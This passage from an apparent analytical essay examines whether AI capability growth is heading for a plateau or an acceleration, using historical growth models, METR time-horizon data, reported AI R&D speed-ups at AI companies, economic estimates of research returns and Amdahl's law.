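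Each mode is an ordinary exponential, so none reaches infinity in finite time. Growth changes abruptly when one mode takes over from another. Farming raised the growth rate about 270-fold, and industry raised it about 57-fold if one skips the 58-year mode. These changes were singularity-like by almost any standard, but growth stayed finite and became steady again afterwards.

In a simpler version with three modes, Hanson noticed that each mode enlarged world output by a factor of a few hundred, or about eight doublings, and grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. He thought this weakly suggested that a new mode might appear within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. A speed-up as large as the one that came with industry would cut the doubling time from 15 years to about three months, and one as large as the one that came with farming would cut it to about three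 weeks. With a hundredfold speed-up, the economy would double every 55 days, and the next eight doublings would take about 14 months.

This is probably the best historical model for an abrupt change without a singularity in the strict sense. It requires only one new mode, not an endless series of ever faster curves, and growth could then remain at the new rate or level off.

Hanson is right to say "weakly", because three modes give only two changes to generalise from. Estimates of early world output are mostly guesses about population multiplied by guesses about income, and the date when farming took over depends on which parts of the world one considers. The model also describes the changes without explaining them, so it can't show that anything is about to cause another.

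Whether new curves arrive faster depends on the timescale. Over two million years, each new growth mode arrived after a much shorter interval than the one before. Within the industrial mode, growth in the richest countries has been fairly steady for a century, and waves in chip density arrived every 6 to 11 years with no sign of speeding up. Two or three great changes can make a long record accelerate even if there is no acceleration in the decades between them.

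### When population left its hyperbola

Population has the most reliable data of the long historical series. Under von Foerster's 1960 formula, it becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. The usual explanation for the long acceleration is a feedback loop in which more people produce more inventions, which support more people.

According to Korotayev, the mathematician Alexey Fomin calculated that population grew about 2.8-fold between each of Panov's later transitions and the next, while the gaps between transitions shrank by a similar factor. If the pace of change is proportional to the number of people, the two series should follow the same curve, and both should stop accelerating at about the same time. But estimates of early population are very uncertain, and Fomin's comparison also has all the problems of Panov's list.

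MacEachern says population left the hyperbola in about 1993, while Korotayev says it did so in the early 1970s. They use different curves. Von Foerster's original constant was about 179 billion, but Korotayev uses 215 billion, which fits the figures up to 1970 more closely. The table compares both curves with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Von Foerster's formula | Korotayev's version | Actual population |
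|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 12.6 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 7.9 |

In the 1960s, population grew faster than von Foerster had predicted, and by 1970 it was well above his curve. Its growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the late 1960s and then fell, while the formula's growth rate kept rising. The formula didn't catch up with the actual population until the mid-1990s. For about twenty years the prediction looked fairly accurate even though the process behind it had stopped, so someone who checked only the total would have missed the change.

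Population growth slowed because families had fewer children. Medicine and sanitation had lowered death rates first, which is why growth in the 1950s and 1960s was so fast. Birth rates then fell as more children survived, more girls went to school, more families moved to cities and contraception became easier to get. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition. Better technology had led to more people as long as parents kept having many children. Once they stopped, new inventions raised incomes instead of population.

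Even without that choice, human biology would have forced population off the hyperbola within about thirty years. On Korotayev's version of the curve, population had to grow by 1.8% a year in 1970, 4% in 2002 and 20% in 2022. Births have rarely, if ever, made a country's population grow by much more than 4% a year, because pregnancies take nine months and people need well over a decade to grow up.

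## Whether a ceiling can be seen before growth slows

World population stayed fairly close to von Foerster's hyperbola for decades after its growth rate began to fall. Judging today whether AI will level off is harder, because forecasters have to find the ceiling before growth has slowed at all.

On a logistic curve, the growth rate is k(1 − A/K), so it falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. Suppose an ability doubles every seven months while it is far below its ceiling. The table shows what an observer would see later, with each doubling time calculated from the growth rate at that moment.

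| Share of ceiling reached | Doubling time | Shortfall from pure exponential growth | Time until the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1 months | 1% | 46 months |
| 10% | 7.8 months | 10% | 22 months |
| 25% | 9.3 months | 25% | 11 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 50% | none |

At a tenth of the ceiling, the doubling time has risen from 7 months to 7.8, and the ability is only 10% below the level that exponential growth would have reached. At the midpoint, it is below that level by a factor of two, but measurements of AI are often uncertain by at least that much.

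The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate. On a logistic curve, 1/A falls exponentially towards 1/K, so three equally spaced measurements are enough to calculate K. If the first two are 10 and 20 and the third is x, then

K = 400 / (40 − x)

| Third measurement | Curve through all three points |
|---|---|
| 36 | Levels off at 100 |
| 38 | Levels off at 200 |
| 39 | Levels off at 400 |
| 39.9 | Levels off at 4,000 |
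| 40 | Grows exponentially for ever |
| 41 | Becomes infinite |

When x is 41, K is negative. The term that normally slows growth in the logistic equation then speeds it up, and A reaches infinity about five and a half intervals after the first measurement. So a difference of 5% in one measurement, between 39 and 41, can separate a plateau from a singularity. More measurements would reduce the effect of random errors, but they would have to be very accurate to distinguish the two outcomes this early.

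METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives much the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own data. When only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data can "yield wildly different asymptotes".

The mistakes may also tend to be underestimates. An Oxford thesis found that fitted S-curves systematically underestimate how far technologies later spread, and Modis's internet forecast was also too low. One likely cause is that a lull between two waves of growth looks just like the approach to a ceiling.

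### Three waves of AI systems

Jin and colleagues tried to find the ceiling of the present wave of AI. They fitted a sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of interest in the field, to a yearly running total of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023.

| Wave | Midpoint | Systems the wave adds in the end |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third | 2024 | 1,665 |

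They concluded that AI was developing fastest in about 2024 and that the third wave would fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there was a fundamental breakthrough. By 2040 the total would be about twice its 2023 level.

On the fitted curve, the third wave had reached about 42% of its ceiling in 2023 and reaches its midpoint just after the data end. The data therefore contain none of the slowdown that would show where the ceiling is. Jin and colleagues define the end of a wave as a fixed multiple of its width after the midpoint, so the fading date follows almost automatically from the fitted midpoint and width.

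They also fitted separate curves to systems from universities, from companies and from collaborations between the two, which allows a check on the result. Added together, these curves give about 770 systems in 2023, the same as the curve for the total. But their third-wave ceilings add up to only about 1,190, compared with 1,665 for the total. Their midpoints are in 2017, 2021 and 2022, all earlier than the total's midpoint of 2024. A total can't be growing fastest when growth in every one of its parts is already slowing. The same data therefore gave two quite different ceilings, depending on whether the three groups were added together before or after fitting.

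Jin and colleagues compared their model with several others using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better. Their model scored 168.55 on the total, a single logistic curve 371.08 and an exponential 443.68. They took this as strong evidence against exponential growth in AI.

In a log-periodic power law, a formula researchers use for finite-time singularities, waves of growth come faster and faster as a critical date approaches. This formula scored 168.88, practically the same as the three logistic curves. By this score, a curve with a permanent plateau and a curve heading for a singularity describe the history of AI about equally well. The three logistic curves had a smaller average percentage error, 3.4% compared with 15.4%. But since the two models are about equally accurate in absolute terms, most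 of that difference must come from early years with few systems, which tell us little about the present wave.

The number of AI systems is also a poor measure of capability, because a minor program counts as much as the best model of the year. AI could improve enormously while the number of well-known systems stayed constant. Jin and colleagues checked their result against the number of research papers on AI, and got a midpoint in late 2024 and a fading date of about 2036. But the number of papers doesn't measure capability either, and those data also end in 2023. The fit for papers on language implausibly puts the midpoint in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

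### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is a more direct measure of capability. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI systems, usually six times each. For each system, METR fits a curve to its chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length at which the chance is 50%. If β were 1, the system would succeed at 80% of tasks a quarter as long as h, and at 20% of tasks four times as long. (This is also a logistic curve, but it describes one system on many tasks and has nothing to do with growth over time.)

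An AI with a time horizon of two hours succeeds, on average, about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It usually works several times faster than a person, and its chance of success varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks around that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

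A time horizon suits this question because it has no built-in maximum. Scores on an ordinary test can't exceed 100%, so they must eventually flatten even if the AI keeps improving. METR found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with no sign of slowing.

### The plateau predicted for 2026

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues argued that a plateau fitted METR's figures just as well. They used the 15 systems that were each the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. A single logistic curve through these points had its midpoint in June 2025, which would mean growth had been slowing for months.

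They also fitted their model that multiplies base ability by reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. They used a logistic curve for each, and the midpoint was in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning had kept the overall trend going while base ability levelled off, and progress would soon stall without another breakthrough of the same size.

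The table gives the average squared error of each curve and its square root, which is the typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

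The logistic curves look much better, but the comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the single logistic curve to minimize the squared error in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, which keeps percentage errors small instead.

When the horizons range from seconds to hours, the sum of squared errors depends almost entirely on the last few systems and measures very little of how well the curve fits earlier years. An error of 10% on GPT-5 adds about 190 to the sum, while predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4, whose actual horizon is about four minutes, adds only 16.

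Ge and colleagues list other weaknesses. Their model has more parameters than METR's, and they tested every curve on the data they used to fit it. They call continued exponential growth plausible and present the plateau as an alternative that deserves equal attention. That is a fair claim about what one could know from the 15 points, but it is also a forecast, which can now be checked against what happened in the following year.

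### What METR measured next

The single logistic curve failed almost at once. GPT-5 appeared two months after the curve's midpoint, so the ceiling can't have been much more than twice GPT-5's horizon, or about four and a half hours. METR added a measurement of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, too late for the data that Ge and colleagues used. In February 2026, the month their paper came out, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The margin of error was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the low end is above the ceiling.

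The model with two abilities lasted longer, because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5 onwards, it would have been about seven hours by then. Both abilities had passed their midpoints, so neither could double again, and the combined ceiling had to be less than four times that, or about 28 hours. It was probably much lower, since base ability was already 19 months past its midpoint.

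METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (40 hours), and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Both versions of the plateau have therefore failed. The doubling time has also fallen from seven months, which is a little more than a threefold rise each year, to 3.6 months, which is a tenfold rise.

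The idea behind the model may still be right, because Ge and colleagues expected a plateau only if there were no more breakthroughs. Someone could now add a third logistic curve for whatever has kept progress going since. The new fit would probably be excellent, but it would be no more helpful than the old one for predicting the next breakthrough. Every chain of S-curves has this weakness. The 2026 measurements do show that a good fit to recent data, even one with a midpoint that seems to be in the past, is poor evidence that a ceiling is near.

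### When the test runs out

A test can reach its ceiling before the AI does. By early 2026 the best systems were solving most of METR's hardest tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the set's 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. To estimate a system's time horizon well, METR needs tasks that the system can do and longer ones that it can't. In May METR added a warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

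The length of the hardest tasks was itself uncertain. METR had increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 in January 2026, but people had been timed on only five of them, and the other times were estimates (METR, 2026). In the spring it was therefore unclear, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out, whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

The November update added much longer tasks, so the acceleration no longer depends on a nearly exhausted test. But the recent part of the trend is now measured on different tasks from the earlier part, which makes any change in slope harder to interpret.

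The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results after allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A plausible systematic error could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the attempts on which people failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, because an error that affects all the systems alike shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

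That is good enough to rule out the plateaus predicted for 2026, but not to detect a curve at a tenth of its ceiling, where the doubling time has lengthened by only 11%. The reanalysis also could not test for one possible bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the times recorded for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the estimated doubling time would be wrong.

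### A scale that may stretch

Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, equal steps in time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve whose slope could vary with that time.

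Difficulty rose in nearly a straight line over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task was little harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The flexible curve also predicted results on tasks that weren't used to fit it better than METR's method did, on all 12 measures tested.

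They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but nobody knows whether the straight line continues for longer tasks. If difficulty rose steeply between one-week and one-month tasks, an AI improving at a steady pace would seem to plateau at one week. If difficulty hardly rose over that range, the same steady improvement would look like an explosion. Anyone who saw either pattern on the chart would have to check the tasks before drawing conclusions about the AI.

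Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting ability directly instead. In their model, each AI has an ability score, each task has a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. The ability scores match the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly, so the trend that looks exponential in hours is roughly a straight line in ability, much as chess programs improve in a straight line on the Elo scale.

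The scale has a similar problem at higher levels of reliability. METR's success curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the top and the bottom separately (METR, 2026). If a new system improves mainly on the hardest tasks, its fitted curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though the system has got no worse at any task. A chart of 80% horizons could then show a slowdown while systems were still improving.

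Cotra doubts that time horizons will mean much beyond a few weeks of work. A one-hour task is hard to divide because each step depends on the one before, whereas a year-long project is usually a collection of smaller tasks that a team can share. If AI systems could divide projects as well as people can, a system that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might be able to take on projects of any size. Its time horizon would then rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. Cotra thinks this approach probably won't fully work, because dividing a large project well is itself a long task.

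### Ceilings on other kinds of work

METR's original tasks all have answers that a computer can check, and AI companies can train their systems directly on such problems. Progress on work without clear answers may follow a separate curve. In METR's November update, AI systems had to design new tests of AI. METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

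The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the gap is very large. He compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied.

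This is a good reason not to treat METR's chart as a forecast for all work, but it is weaker evidence of a ceiling. The extrapolated horizons were converted from another index of AI ability, not measured in METR's own tests of those systems, and a few months is a short time to measure a trend. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses, and that would hold down the success rate however good the AI was. Most importantly, a low level of ability doesn't show how high the ceiling is, because an ability could be low when it is at only 1% of its ceiling and most of its growth is still to come.

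### How the forecasts have turned out

In recent years, experienced forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI would progress. That is a reason to doubt that they could recognise a ceiling in advance, though they might still do so even if the curves can't reveal one.

Cotra's forecast is unusually easy to check. In January 2026 she expected the best time horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. The old trend implied a little less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case progress had sped up. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. In November, with about six weeks of the year left, METR reportedly measured a time horizon of a working week, which is well above her January forecast and well below her revised one. She may have underestimated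 AI progress in January and overcorrected in March.

Forecasters also underestimated AI in mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave AI a very small chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts thought it more likely but still improbable. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced results at the gold-medal level.

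Failed predictions of a plateau are a reason to be more sceptical of anyone who says AI is about to level off, but they can't show that it won't. Suppose an ability doubles 20 times before it reaches its ceiling. A forecaster who always predicts another doubling will be right 20 times and then wrong, and nothing in those 20 successes would have warned of the failure. Someone who always predicts a plateau will be right on the 21st try, without having known any more about the ceiling.

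## Whether AI is linking the curves, and what slows it

The way companies make progress gives a clue to how close AI is to its ceiling, which a growth curve can't show. If AI now does enough of the research to speed up its own improvement, each gain brings the next one sooner. AI could also link fields that used to advance separately, such as mathematics, computer security and medicine.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

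Between August and October 2026, METR looked for such a loop inside Anthropic. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies only to well-specified tasks, meaning those a computer can grade.

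The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

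The estimated speed-up also depends on when the faster trend began. In the spring, Anthropic's own estimate was 1.86 if it began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it began with Claude Opus 4.6 a few months later.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI can't yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, but Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So AI development still depends on people using AI to build the next AI.

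Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. The 80% is therefore an informed opinion that outsiders can't reproduce.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August report on the risks of automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

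### A feedback loop or another S-curve?

Anthropic's progress could have sped up without any feedback, perhaps because it got the same gain from reasoning as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's ECI scores started to rise about twice as fast after it introduced its first reasoning model in 2024. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's scores did not start to rise faster in 2024. Their rate of increase roughly doubled in late 2025.

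On that account, METR measured the arrival of a new S-curve, as Kurzweil would expect, and the acceleration would fade as the gains from reasoning ran out. If AI assistance were the cause, one would also expect a second speed-up at OpenAI, whose engineers use coding agents too. nostalgebraist sees no sign that the industry as a whole has sped up twice. METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025 fits this account, but its view that AI now drives most of the acceleration does not.

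A one-time jump could also be mistaken for a steeper slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's chart and found that the data fit quite well with a large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The jump alone would be good evidence that Mythos was a better model, but not that progress had started to speed up further progress. The steeper slope afterwards is more relevant to that question, but it rests on few models.

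### Seven times faster at OpenAI

In November, OpenAI published its own record, covering pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of success is perplexity. A model with a perplexity of three is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among three equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses loss figures for 13 models, all tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The change is striking because standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, since each tenfold increase in computing power normally reduces the loss by less than the previous one.

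gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another pseudonymous critic, argues that ordinary delays could explain most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model of March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If researchers released a two-year backlog over nine months, on top of nine months of normal work, progress would run at about 3.7 times its normal pace. The rest might come from computing power that OpenAI had not yet used for pretraining, which gw also mentions, or from an unusually slow earlier trend. A backlog can only be released once, so on this explanation the pace should drop again in 2027.

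Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3.

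In 2026, conversely, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but the capability indexes did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), on the Swedish technology site Techkoll. Whatever the reason, one can't multiply OpenAI's seven by Anthropic's two or treat them as measurements of the same acceleration.

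### Estimates of r

Acceleration is possible only if r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research effort, is above 1. r cannot be calculated from either company's record. Economists estimate it by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast research effort grew.

The best-known estimates of r come from Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Even so, the number of transistors grew so fast that r was about 5. For the whole American economy, r was only about 0.3. Both estimates assume that researchers don't duplicate one another's work.

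| What researchers were improving | Approximate r |
|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 0.3 |
| Software for AI | 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Transistors on a chip | 5 |

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, the central assumption for AI software is slightly above the threshold, but the range includes values far below it.

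The estimates vary partly because they use different measures of progress. Doubling the transistors on a chip, for example, far less than doubles what people can do with it. In AI, the number of researchers and the computing power for their experiments grew together, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress. If it was mostly computing power, large numbers of artificial researchers with the same chips would achieve much less than these estimates imply. The value of r can also fall over time, because the easy improvements come first.

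### Is the loop strong enough?

By Naam's calculation in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026), the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He saw no signs of acceleration in the data, and argued that keeping up the same pace of progress takes exponentially more resources as ideas get harder to find. He still expected very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology.

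If a loop needs a strength of 1 to sustain itself, Naam's figures put its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2. Suppose that people alone would improve AI by one unit a year, and that each unit of progress leads to another s units through AI's help. Then the total is

1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s)

as long as s is below 1. With a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, feedback makes progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. To make it twice as fast, the strength must be 0.5, and progress then settles at the higher pace without accelerating further. So a doubling of the pace does not show that the loop is past the point of explosion. (The formula gives the pace after the feedback has had time to work through, so it's only a rough guide to a single year.)

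The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew much stronger conclusions from METR's figures. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. It also considers a figure of 1.2 for May. By the formula above, the strength of the loop would have been 0.17 in May, inside Naam's range, and 0.41 in November. Naam's range could then have been about right for the spring and too low by the autumn. If the strength kept rising at that rate, it would pass 1 in about January 2028, although two uncertain points are a poor basis for a trend.

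All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI. They put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. The 2027 date does not depend on an explosion having begun, because one of their methods extrapolates the recent pace with no further speed-up from automation and still predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of that year.

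The new forecasts depend heavily on METR's estimate, which the forecasters call their biggest single source of evidence. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. They don't know why the model failed, but they still used it for one of the new forecasts, after discarding the simulated histories that didn't match METR's figure. That is a reasonable way to update a model, but it can't correct a mistake in the model's structure.

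### What a doubling would require

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of computing power and software efficiency. If both were growing equally fast and only software sped up, software efficiency would have to grow three times as fast as before to double the total. If software efficiency had been growing twice as fast as computing power, it would have to grow 2.5 times as fast as before.

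Improving software also takes computing power, because researchers need to test their ideas. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally, and each can partly replace the other, tripling software progress requires nine times as much work. Ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones faster, so Cotra's final estimate is about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve.

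The result is very sensitive to the first number. The table gives the result for several values of that number, assuming that software and computing power had been growing equally fast and leaving out the harder ideas.

| Speed-up of overall progress from AI | Speed-up needed in software | Speed-up needed in researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

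METR estimated a 1.4-fold acceleration when it included all developers. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, it would contribute a factor of about 1.3, and researchers would need to work less than three times as fast, rather than ten times.

Independent evidence comes from Anthropic, where the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to calculate that the increase still implies coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree. His estimate is well below Cotra's figure of ten, but it refers to the spring and leaves out every kind of AI help other than coding agents.

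Naam and his opponents agree that AI helps with research and that ideas get harder to find. They differ mostly on whether progress has accelerated and whether tasks that a computer can grade are a fair guide to research as a whole. The evidence for acceleration has grown stronger since Naam wrote, but not for messy research, where METR says the link to benchmark scores is uncertain. Cotra's main conclusion, superintelligence within a year, holds only "if acceleration compounds".

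### Discoveries in other fields

AI has made impressive discoveries outside its own field, but a few successes don't show that a field is advancing faster. People might have made the same discoveries without AI, or set aside other work to make them. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) therefore compares the rate of discovery in three areas before and after January 2026. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that it probably still contains some mistakes.

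| Measure | Before 2026 | 2026 | Has the rate changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws found in cURL, a program for transferring data | 9 in 2025 | 36 by late June | Yes, about eightfold |
| Security flaws found in OpenSSL, an encryption program | 6 in 2025 | 39 by early August | Yes, about elevenfold |
| Solutions to Ben Green's 100 open problems in mathematics | Just under 2 a year | 3 by August, one of them partial | Possibly |
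| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 Elo points a year | No visible change | No |

The clearest change is in computer security, where researchers are finding flaws faster. Some of the extra flaws are more than trivial. In cURL, the number above the lowest level of severity rose from 2 in 2025 to 14 in the first half of 2026. But exploitation has sped up much less than discovery. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws on record grew by 45%, while the number known to have been exploited grew by 10%.

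AI has produced major individual results in mathematics. In 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, one of the 18 problems that Stephen Smale set in 1998 for the next century. OpenAI's Astra settled half of one of Green's problems by constructing a non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that rearrangements of finite sets can't approximate. The rate at which problems are solved is harder to measure, because lists of famous problems are short. If solutions to Green's problems had kept arriving at the old rate, there would have been about an 11% chance of three or more by mid-August, which is only weak evidence that the rate has risen.

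The number of papers has risen. New papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, went from 377 in January to 743 in July. But more papers need not mean more knowledge. In *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), the economist James Brand analyses papers up to June and finds no increase in the number of theorems, figures or tables per paper. Authors have become more productive mostly by joining larger teams. AI has grown faster than any other field, so one of the main effects of language models on open research may be more research about language models.

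A huge gain in one step of a process can leave the final result almost unchanged. In biology, AI removed a difficult step when Google DeepMind released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins in July 2022, about a thousand times as many as biologists had worked out by experiment. But drug development as a whole has not yet sped up. From 2018 to 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 37 and 59 new drugs a year, with no upward trend. Drugs take about a decade to develop, so it is too early to call this a failure.

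Advances in algorithms matter much more to a feedback loop than security flaws or theorems do, because better algorithms can make AI cheaper or more capable. METR found no clear acceleration by August in any of the seven records of algorithmic progress it examined. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had made only five of the contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. METR finds this puzzling because researchers had reported that AI could cheaply set new records on such problems.

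Secrecy could be part of the answer. Companies have good reason to keep better training methods secret, and Anthropic has limited how much its public models help with building frontier systems. So the public record could stay flat even if progress inside the companies had doubled. In security, by contrast, companies have spent heavily on using AI to find flaws and have then published them. Money may therefore explain some of the apparent difference in how well AI suits each field.

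### Why the slowest step sets the pace

Suppose that a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 of them instant. The other 20 remain, so the project is only five times as fast, however good the AI becomes. The general rule, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/x)

where p is the share of the original time that AI can speed up and x is how many times faster it makes that part.

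| Share AI can speed up | If that part is 10 times faster | If that part is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

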